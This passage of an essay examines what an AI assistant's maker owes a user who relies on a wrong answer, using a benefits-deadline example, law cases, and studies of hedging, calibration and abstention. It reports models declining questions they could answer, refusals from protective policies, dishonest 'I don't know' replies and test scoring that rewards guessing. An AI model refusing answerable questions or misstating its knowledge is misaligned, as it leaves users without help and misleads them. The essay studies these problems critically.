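Suppose the company discovers on the tenth day that the limit is 14 days. Mara still has four days left, and a clerk who had made the same mistake could phone her. She is unlikely to discover the mistake herself, because she thinks she knows the deadline and has stopped looking for it. Krista Lawlor, whose account Nickel describes, thinks an assurance is meant to end inquiry, at least provisionally. The party that caused Mara to stop looking therefore has a particular reason to warn her.

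The assistant can correct itself during the conversation if it comes across the regulation or Mara shows it the right page. Afterwards, an assistant that keeps no record of the conversation can't correct the mistake, because it has no information that she asked. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, but those won't help if Mara doesn't open the app again before the deadline. Even if the assistant admits the mistake to Mara, it may tell her neighbour "30 days" an hour later unless someone updates the model or its sources.

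The company therefore has to make the correction. Even if the model can't access the earlier conversation, the company may have stored it. If so, it could message the people who asked about this benefit. If it can't identify them, it could post a notice where users will see it, and it should at least fix the answer for the next person. Marchal and colleagues suggest public records of significant model updates, or retractions of outputs that were demonstrably false. These would help researchers and journalists, but Mara is unlikely to see one in the next four days.

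Privacy is a serious objection. To warn Mara, the company must keep a record that she asked about a refused benefit, which she might want deleted. It could let her choose whether to receive corrections to this answer. If she said yes, the company would need to store only the topic, the date and a way to reach her, and could delete them once the deadline had passed.

If the company had to correct only the mistakes it knew about, it would also have a reason not to look for more, since rechecking its answers whenever the regulations changed would uncover many errors to correct. The duty to correct therefore has to include a reasonable effort to find mistakes.

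### Not inviting too much trust

Hinchman holds that it isn't reasonable to trust a speaker who is untrustworthy on the subject, even if the hearer has no evidence of this. If a company knows its assistant is unreliable about rare benefits but still invites users to trust the assistant's answers about them, it leads those users into a mistake they can't detect.

Companies can invite trust through advertising as well as through their AI's answers. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compare developers' descriptions of their products with their warnings. Microsoft described its Bing assistant as "like having a research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner", but warned elsewhere that its replies could sound convincing yet be incomplete or inaccurate.

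The duty is to invite as much trust as the assistant deserves. A company could object that adults decide for themselves how much to trust a product, and that too little trust also does harm. If it understated its assistant's reliability, some users would ignore correct answers and ask a friend who knows less. But the duty accounts for that harm, because it sometimes means inviting more trust. If the assistant is much more accurate about common benefits than about rare ones, it should encourage people to rely on it more for the common ones.

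### Standards and the law

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard rises as AI improves, so an error that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent now. A wrong deadline that the assistant could easily have looked up would probably count. The paper also proposed that institutions evaluate systems before and after release.

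Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their own standards. Anthropic requires a model's confidence to match the evidence, which addresses the duty not to invite too much trust. OpenAI asks its assistant to be forthright about what it knows, which also bears on disclosure. But these provisions describe how a model should behave in a conversation, so the company would need its own procedure to warn Mara on the tenth day.

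Marchal and colleagues want experts to test systems against agreed levels of competence in particular fields before the systems are widely deployed. They also want the public to help decide what error rates are unacceptable in areas such as medicine and law, and they call for ways to obtain redress. These measures would cover most of what Mara needs, but they are a research proposal and don't commit Google to anything.

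Wachter and colleagues want the law to impose a duty to tell the truth. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about "careless speech", plausible and confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. They fear that these answers will gradually degrade science, education and the knowledge that democratic societies share. They surveyed European law and found only limited duties of this kind, mostly for particular professions, sectors and state bodies. The precedent they find most promising is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice found Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

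They propose that providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, be required to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to use open, democratic processes to align their models with reliable, varied and representative sources. Much of this concerns harm to society that no single wrong answer causes. Variety matters for a contested question in history, but Mara needs one number from one regulation. A duty owed to the public also might not let her claim anything for her lost appeal.

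A Canadian customer did win such a claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline then refused him the reduction because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, since it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

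The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada was also answering questions about its own fares, whereas the company behind a general-purpose assistant doesn't set, for example, the appeal deadlines that users ask about. But the tribunal's reasoning fits the assurance view well. The airline invited customers to ask, Moffatt relied on the answer, and the airline was held responsible for it, whether or not software can assert anything.

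In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, so nobody had deferred as Moffatt did. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.

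## Whether hedging meets the obligation

The warnings that helped OpenAI in the *Walters* case covered every answer ChatGPT gave, whereas a hedge covers only one, as when an assistant tells Mara "It's probably 30 days". If the limit turns out to be 14 days, the company could point to "probably" and say the assistant never promised her 30. Whether that answers her complaint depends on what "probably" committed the assistant to and whether Mara could have learned anything from it.

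### What a hedge changes

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) defines a hedge as an expression that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. Some hedges name a weak attitude ("I think", "I suspect") and others point to weak evidence ("reportedly", "perhaps"). The same word can hedge the answer to one question but not to another. "Jane probably left" is a weakened answer to "Who left the party?" but a full-strength claim about probabilities when the question is "Who probably left?"

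Benton and van Elswyk argue that a hedge signals a position short of knowledge. It is odd to say "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did", because someone who knows doesn't need to hedge. A speaker who hedges takes on less responsibility because the claim only has to be probable on their evidence, which is an easier standard to meet than knowledge.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hedged claim is still an assertion. If it is, the knowledge norm, which permits asserting only what one knows, is too strict, since someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" does nothing wrong by only guessing. Benton and van Elswyk suggest that defenders of the norm could treat hedged claims as a different speech act. An AI company might welcome this view, because adding "probably" would then exempt its assistant's answer from the norm of assertion.

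Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* closes that gap with a broader rule. He holds that a declarative sentence signals the speaker's position towards its content, which is knowledge unless a hedge signals something weaker. Speakers must be in the position they signal, and their words alone entitle hearers to adopt a position no stronger than the one signalled.

| What the speaker tells Mara | What the speaker needs | The most Mara may conclude from this alone |
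|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | To know it | That she has 30 days |
| "You have 30 days, I think" | To think so | What the speaker thinks, held no more firmly |
| "Probably 30 days" | Evidence that makes it probable | That 30 days is probable |
| "It's possible you have 30 days" | Evidence that leaves it possible | That 30 days is one possibility |

So "probably" replaces one requirement with another. The assistant breaks van Elswyk's rule if it says "It's probably 30 days" when its evidence makes 14 days more likely. Mara can no longer fairly ask "How do you know?", but she can ask why 30 days is probable, and the assistant owes her an answer. If her sister asks the same question, Mara can refer her to the assistant. But if Mara drops the hedge and tells her sister she has 30 days, she has to defend that stronger claim herself.

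Van Elswyk thinks hedges exist because they benefit hearers as well as speakers. Without them, a speaker who had useful but inconclusive evidence could only keep quiet or pretend to know. A hedge lets the speaker pass the information on with a warning about the risk of believing it.

His rule still allows speakers to hedge too much. Anyone who knows something also thinks it, so an assistant that has just read the regulation could say "I think it's 30 days" without breaking the rule. Van Elswyk calls this strategic hedging. The speaker takes on less responsibility, and the hearer is entitled only to a weaker belief than the evidence supports. A person can always say he felt unsure, which makes him hard to catch, but a company should be easier to catch because anyone with its test results can see whether the hedged answers are nearly always right.

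### How much "I believe" concedes

Philosophers disagree about what speakers concede when they use the common hedge "I believe". In *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle imagine someone asking what a talk was about. "The talk was about population ethics, I believe" is clearly a weaker answer than the same sentence without "I believe". They use this to argue against the view that people should believe only what they know. If that view were right, a speaker who said "I believe" would still be committed to knowing what the talk was about, so the hedge wouldn't weaken the answer.

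Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle make a similar argument against the justification norm. If a flat assertion required only reasonable belief, adding "I reasonably believe" shouldn't weaken it, but it does. One could reply that the added words only hint that the speaker doesn't know. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that the statement still sounds hedged when the speaker tries to cancel this hint, as in "or so I think, at least". But "at least" may not cancel the hint completely.

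Lauffer's *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity* argues that knowledge is the norm of both belief and assertion. On his account, there are many ways of knowing something, and a conversation can call for a particular one. Someone who has hated every tomato-based drink he has tried may know that Bloody Marys are disgusting without having tasted one. But if a friend asks how they taste, he shouldn't flatly say "disgusting", because the question calls for knowledge from tasting one. He can say "I believe they're disgusting", even though on Lauffer's view he knows it.

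Lauffer's account fits an assistant that reliably learned the time limit in training but hasn't checked the current regulation. "I believe it's 30 days" would warn Mara that the answer lacks the kind of backing she expects. "I haven't checked the current regulation" would be clearer, because she would learn what is missing. This wording also avoids the question of whether a model has beliefs.

### Twenty hedges in a hundred answers

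An assistant can choose a hedge that suits each answer and still not help its users. Suppose an assistant less accurate than Mara's gets 80 of 100 deadlines right and hedges 20 of its answers. The hedges are more useful the more of the 20 wrong answers they mark.

| Where the hedges fall | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on errors | 5 of 20 (25%) | 75 of 80 (94%) |
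| At random | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

A user who checks only the 20 hedged answers will find 15 of the 20 mistakes if the hedges fall mostly on errors, but only about four if the hedges fall at random, which is no better than checking 20 answers picked at random.

The wording of a hedge matters as well as its placement. "Probably" would suit the random hedges, since each of those answers has an 80% chance of being right, but not the well-placed ones, since only a quarter of those answers are right. For those, the assistant should say something like "It might be 30 days, but I'm not at all sure".

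*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the same difference as one between calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if, say, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. An assistant that was right 80% of the time and said "I'm 80% sure" with every answer would be calibrated but wouldn't discriminate at all. Hearing this once would still help Mara, because she doesn't know the success rate and might post her appeal earlier, but she would gain nothing from hearing it again with the next answer.

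Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In the example with well-placed hedges, the chance that the right answer is unhedged and the wrong one hedged is 75/80 × 15/20, or about 0.70. The chance of a tie is about 0.28, so the score is about 0.84. That is near the top of the range Yona and colleagues found, with published results on realistic factual questions clustering between 0.70 and 0.85. Several of those results come from older models such as GPT-4, so the best current models may do better.

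Even with hedges this good, five of the 80 unhedged answers are wrong, and the people who receive them get no warning. If the lottery argument is right, a 94% success rate isn't enough by itself to justify stating any of the 80 without a hedge.

### How people respond

Good hedges help only if people act on them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle. A person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI which piece to place, for example "the pink spiral piece". The AI can see 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern, so it may pick the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded moves, of which only about 36% were correct. Participants imagined themselves in the instructor's place and said whether they would accept each move or do something about it, such as undoing it.

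Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

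With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description and the well-placed hedges each cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points, even though the hedges covered only about half of the wrong moves. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which a real assistant can't do.

When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people were no better at telling correct moves from wrong ones than with the description alone. Acceptance of correct moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. For wrong moves without a hedge, it rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the move was correct.

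These hedges were close to random, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. A model whose uncertainty better predicted its errors might produce useful hedges.

A puzzle also differs from a question about a deadline. The participants knew which piece the instructor wanted, so they could compare a precise description with the instruction. "30 days" is already precise, but Mara can't check it unless the assistant also shows her the regulation. The participants judged recordings and had nothing to lose, whereas Mara might take more care because her appeal depends on the answer. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to factual answers. It seems more likely that misplaced hedges would do similar harm, since a user who can't check an answer is even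 less likely to notice that a hedge is in the wrong place.

In an earlier study, published in 2024, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues compared confident answers with ones that began "I'm not sure, but..." Poelitz and colleagues report that the hedge made users less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them, which shows that people notice a hedge of this kind. But lower acceptance helps users only if they reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, so a study has to count the two separately, as the puzzle experiment did.

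The wording of a hedge also strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "It's most likely" scored 84%, the same as "I am sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, if a company added "most likely" to its assistant's doubtful answers, users might rely on them just as much as before.

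### Whether models' words match their accuracy

Ideally, a company's model would itself signal which answers to doubt. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to spread its confidence over the available pieces. Its confidence in the piece it had placed averaged 55%, and it was right 53% of the time, so its average confidence was about right. But its confidence only weakly separated right placements from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.65. It also rarely volunteered its doubts, asking for clarification on 3.5% of instructions about pieces. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did so on 16.7% and 6.2%.

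The models handled look-alikes especially poorly. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. A model often shifted its confidence to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones. Similarly, if two benefits had similar names but different time limits, the assistant might confidently give Mara the limit for the wrong one.

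Yona and colleagues agree that models are currently poor at conveying their uncertainty, and propose a more modest goal, faithful uncertainty. A model's confident answers should be ones it would probably repeat if asked again, and its hedged answers ones it would probably contradict. They think developers can achieve this because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on whether the answer is correct. They would also reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a suitably hedged mistake wouldn't count.

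Faithful uncertainty would help when the assistant guesses a different deadline each time, but not when it always gives the same wrong one, because its confidence would then be faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. That may be true of the model, but if the company's tests show that answers about rare benefits are right only 65% of the time, the company can have the assistant hedge those answers however consistent they are.

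*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a track record in roughly this way. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts the estimate using data on which earlier answers were right. It then looks up hedging phrases that match the adjusted level, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. In tests on five models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions the researchers had prepared the system for. They still describe calibration in words as "largely unsolved". One difficulty is that readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities, so the system assigns each phrase a range. Language models, not people, rated the phrases, so it isn't clear that Mara would read them as intended.

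A model given the right probability may still choose the wrong words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4. Each model was given 100 sampled probabilities for an event such as a flood and asked to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their choices didn't follow the order of the probabilities well enough. For example, a model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did even worse when describing how certain the prediction was. Giving them summary figures instead of the raw samples didn't solve the problem. The probabilities came from outside the models, so the study doesn't measure how well models detect errors in their own answers.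 The results suggest that a company should choose the phrases itself and test them.

An assistant may also hedge because of the topic rather than the evidence. In *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, Zhu (2026) found that ChatGPT-3.5 inconsistently hedged or refused generalisations about social groups, including well-documented ones, such as that women are more likely to be attacked when walking alone at night. Newer models may behave differently. But if an assistant hedges because a subject is sensitive, a user might wrongly conclude that the evidence is weak. For instance, someone asking about a disability benefit might get a hesitant answer even though the rule is clear.

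### A warning on every answer

Companies can avoid the problem of where to put hedges by attaching one warning to everything. In January 2026, ChatGPT's warning was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a chat in which a bot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first saw a notice that the bot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

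The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the bot or how credible they found its information. They rated the bot as slightly less objective, but the difference was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for one that mattered. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made far more difference. More than half the participants failed a check on the notice, but excluding them didn't substantially change the results. The researchers suggest that the notice may have been too generic.

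The bot's information was correct, so people who ignored the disclaimer made no mistake. The experiment also measured opinions rather than whether anyone acted on the information. It therefore can't show whether a disclaimer would protect someone from a wrong answer.

A simpler reason for doubt is that a warning on every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 100 answers, they would have to check all 100 to find the 20 errors, whereas well-placed hedges would lead them to 15 errors in 20 checks. The warning also leaves the checking to the people least able to do it. Mara asked the assistant because she didn't know where to find the time limit, and she would have to find it to check the answer.

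Van Elswyk contrasts hedges with phrases such as "Don't hold me to this", which reduce the speaker's responsibility without indicating how good the evidence is. He argues that if hedges did only that, hearers would gain nothing from them and would have some reason to suspect deception. A general disclaimer is similar in that it may well be honest, but it protects the company more than it informs Mara.

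A general warning could still correct a false expectation, as the café owner could by explaining what her green stickers mean. But the warning has to be specific. "Can make mistakes" is true of every clerk and reference book, whereas Mara could use a warning like "About one in ten of our answers on appeal deadlines is wrong." If the assistant also linked to the regulation, she could easily follow the advice to check.

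### When a hedge is enough

Suppose the assistant had told Mara, "I think it's 30 days, but I couldn't find the current regulation. Your refusal letter should give the time limit." If she had then waited until the fourth week without looking at the letter, she would have had much less to complain about, because she would have known that the answer was doubtful, why, and how to settle it.

This reply is adequate only if the assistant actually looked. A clerk who says "Probably 30 days" without opening the regulation on his desk has been honest about his evidence, but he should have checked. The same goes for an assistant that could have searched and didn't. If hedging were enough, a company could save money by skipping the search and adding "probably" to every answer.

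The company also has to know how well its hedges work. For each kind of question, it can compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. If the two rates are close, the hedges are useless. If the hedged answers are nearly always right, the assistant is hedging too much, and users may ignore good answers or stop noticing the hedges. The company also needs to test the unhedged answers separately, because users will rely on them more once they learn that the assistant hedges when unsure. It should also try its hedging phrases on real users, since words that sound cautious to a developer may not sound that way to Mara.

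Even a well-tested hedge does little to help someone who can't act on it. Mara has several days to find her letter, but a person who asks on a Sunday evening whether Monday is too late can't wait for the benefits office to open. The assistant would help that person more by saying that it isn't sure of the deadline and that they should send the appeal tonight if they can.

A hedge doesn't cancel the duty to correct mistakes either. If the company discovers on the tenth day that the limit is 14 days, it should still try to tell Mara. But warning her is less pressing than it would be after a flat answer, because the hedge gave her a reason to keep looking.

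Sometimes the assistant's evidence is so weak that giving a deadline may do harm, even with a hedge. In the example with well-placed hedges, three out of four hedged deadlines are wrong. Mara might remember "30 days" after she has forgotten "I'm not at all sure", and she would then have been better off if the assistant had only told her to check her letter.

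## Whether declining to answer meets the obligation

An assistant that declines to give Mara a deadline can't give her a wrong one, and it breaks no norm of assertion. The truth, knowledge and justification norms all have the form "assert p only if p has C", so they forbid some assertions but never require one. An assistant that never answered any question would satisfy all of them but help nobody. If Mara has a right to complain about getting no answer, that right must come from some other duty.

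### Where a duty to answer could come from

Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. If the clerk knows the limit but tells Mara only "There is a time limit", his reply is true and well founded but doesn't help her. Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should also not say things they lack adequate evidence for. Together, the maxims give the assistant a reason to share the information it has without making up the rest.

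A company can also take on a duty to answer by offering help. If it advertises an assistant for benefits questions, Mara may ask it instead of queuing at an advice centre, and she has wasted her time if it declines a question it could have answered. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant takes on less of this duty. Even the benefits assistant needn't answer everything, since it can still help by referring Mara to someone else, as a doctor does by referring a patient to a specialist.

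Sometimes a person's need is enough to create a duty to answer. A passer-by who knows the way to the hospital should tell an injured stranger, even though she has not promised to help. Her duty is stronger if nobody else is around. Similarly, a user who has no adviser and whose appeal may be due tomorrow has a stronger claim to an answer than a student revising for an exam.

These are all duties to help, so a reply that doesn't give a deadline can sometimes meet them, and a wild guess doesn't meet them merely because it is an answer.

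### "I don't know" is an assertion

Someone who stays silent asserts nothing, but someone who says "I don't know" makes a claim about their own knowledge, which is false if they do know. A clerk who has just read the regulation and says "I don't know" to get rid of a visitor has lied to her. People can also be sincerely wrong about what they know, like someone who says she doesn't know the words of a song and then sings along.

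Some AI systems may often decline questions they could have answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. When it had to choose one, it was right 63.7% of the time. When the researchers let it decline and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its choices were otherwise unchanged, it would have been right on about six in ten of the questions it declined. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so some of those answers would have been lucky, but probably not all.

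An assistant may also decline for reasons other than ignorance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science when another model retried the questions it refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. The refusals came from Anthropic's protective policies. In such cases, replying "I don't know" rather than "I can't help with that" would often be dishonest. The same objection applies to the reply "I'm not sure", which OpenAI's Model Spec allows from a bot instructed to conceal which model it runs on.

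Even a true "I don't know" can mislead. Mara would probably take it to mean the assistant had no easy way to find out. If it could have searched for the regulation in a few seconds, "I haven't looked" would be more accurate, and she would reasonably ask it to look.

### Why models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops OpenAI's explanation that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten influential tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score that reply below one with factual errors.

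The first stage of training makes some of these errors unavoidable. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times. The time limit for an obscure benefit may appear as rarely as a birthday. Search helps, but the same grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, as the 2025 preprint from OpenAI points out.

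Kalai and colleagues also show how grading models only on accuracy can discourage a change that reduces wrong answers. They had four leading models of the time answer 4,326 factual questions twice, and kept an answer only if the two attempts agreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right ones from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

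A low accuracy score also doesn't always mean that a model knows less. In the researchers' own comparison, GPT-5-mini again abstained much more than the older o4-mini and got fewer answers right. When they told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score it. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, while an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

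p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator of the last fraction is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. At t = 0.5, an error loses 1 point, and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, and the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

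For Mara, t should depend on what she stands to lose. Suppose a wrong deadline would cost her a £1,000 benefit, and a non-answer would cost her £20 worth of time looking for the letter. The expected cost of answering is then (1 − p) × £1,000, which is below £20 only if p is above 0.98. In general, t is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a non-answer to the cost of an error. Her assistant is right 90% of the time, so answering would cost her £100 on average, compared with £20 for a non-answer, and it should decline.

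But if she has lost the letter and the benefits office is closed, a non-answer might leave her with a 30% chance of missing the deadline. The cost of not answering then rises to £300 and t falls to 0.7, so the same 90% answer is now worth giving. This rule includes the cost of not answering, which a norm of assertion leaves out.

The direction of an error also matters. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating how much a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake in helping a student. If the limit is 14 days and the assistant says 30, Mara may lose her chance to appeal. If the limit is 30 and it says 14, she will probably post the appeal early. But if she asks on the twentieth day, that answer might lead her to give up while she still has time. The right threshold therefore depends on the answer and on when she asks.

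### Probability and knowledge

A probability threshold can't express the knowledge norm. For any threshold t below 1, a large enough lottery has tickets whose chance of losing exceeds t, yet on Williamson's view nobody may flatly say, on those odds alone, that a particular ticket lost. Setting t at 1 doesn't help, because the penalty for an error becomes infinite and the assistant could say almost nothing. The rule is closer to a justification norm that requires better evidence when more is at stake.

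If Mara cares only about her expected loss, she has no reason to mind. But the company has to keep its estimate of p correct after the law changes, and it can't do that from a past success rate alone. It could therefore use both standards, requiring a source that is still in force and then applying a threshold to the chance that the assistant has misread it.

The rule also doesn't cover how to word an answer. With t at 0.7, giving Mara an answer that is 90% likely to be right is better than declining, but "You have 30 days" would still present a probable answer as a known one. A hedged answer would be better, but the scoring rule has no separate category for it. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining is a simplification.

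### Who should choose the threshold

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but as Kalai and colleagues observe, it doesn't specify by how much. They say the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. For tests, they recommend stating a confidence threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because a model can then adjust to it, but real users rarely state one.

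A company knows how often its assistant has been right, but it doesn't bear the loss if Mara's appeal fails, so it may set t too low to please users with answers. A company that fears claims like Moffatt's against Air Canada might set t too high, because few people would sue over "I don't know". Mara knows better than the company how much an error would harm her, but she doesn't know how likely one is.

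It would make sense for the company and Mara to share the choice. The company could set and publish a default for each kind of question, with outside advice in areas such as law and medicine. Mara could then change it for her own case by explaining her situation or asking for a best guess. The assistant would need to tell her roughly how often such guesses are right, because her consent to one wouldn't mean much if she thought they were nearly always correct.

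### Whether models apply the threshold

Stating a threshold helps only if the model follows it. In experiments by Kalai and colleagues, the four models mostly abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all of them scored below zero with a single attempt, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested what makes models abstain, using four small open models, each at three stages of training. At a threshold of t = 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When he added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

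The abstention rate was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But without the added line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 made the models abstain slightly less, not more. Depending on the model, they also declined up to 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged only about 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

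The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did respond to thresholds, though not precisely. GPT-4o was too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it declined about half the time even when its confidence in an answer was 80%. Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence directly influences abstention. They found patterns in Gemma's internal activity that differed between high and low confidence, and strengthened one or the other while the model answered. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

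This is better evidence that the model's confidence drives abstention than that its knowledge does. Its confidence predicted its correctness only weakly, with a discrimination score of 0.62, so a model that consistently abstains when its confidence is low can still decline questions it would have answered correctly.

Models may also lean towards answering a question even when their internal activity indicates that it is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds fairly well, yet on average they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Earlier parts of the model increased the tendency to answer, and later parts reduced it, often by too little. A small program that used this internal activity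 to decide whether to answer was correct 12.2 percentage points more often, and it also reduced needless abstentions.

These results suggest that a company shouldn't just write "answer only if you are 98% sure" in the assistant's instructions. It could apply the threshold outside the model. Moon also tried this. He had each model judge whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold t. The models then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

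The conversion didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon set it using one collection of trivia and applied it to another, the models scored worse at t = 0.75 than if they had always abstained. The company would need to set the conversion using real questions about appeal deadlines, including some about rare benefits.

The effects of training were also fragile. One model that Moon trained to follow thresholds answered only 1% of questions at t = 0.75, but more than 93% when he added "Keep your reply to a few words". His main results come from small models, so leading models may be more robust, but a company should still test its assistant with the kinds of wording its users choose.

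### Right, wrong and unanswered

Developers now have more reason to care about abstention than when most leaderboards counted only correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. An error therefore loses as many points as a right answer gains, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, scores 54, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

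The published scores and error rates are enough to work out what two of the leading models did. The last two columns show how many points each would earn per 100 questions at different thresholds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | about 45 |

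Fable gives more correct answers and would rank higher on accuracy alone. Gemini declines to answer many more questions and makes far fewer errors, so its lead grows as the penalty for errors rises. The choice of t can therefore decide which model looks better. At the threshold of 0.98 that suited Mara when she had her letter, both would score far below zero. But the questions are hard and neither model was working to that threshold, so the figures don't predict how they would do on appeal deadlines.

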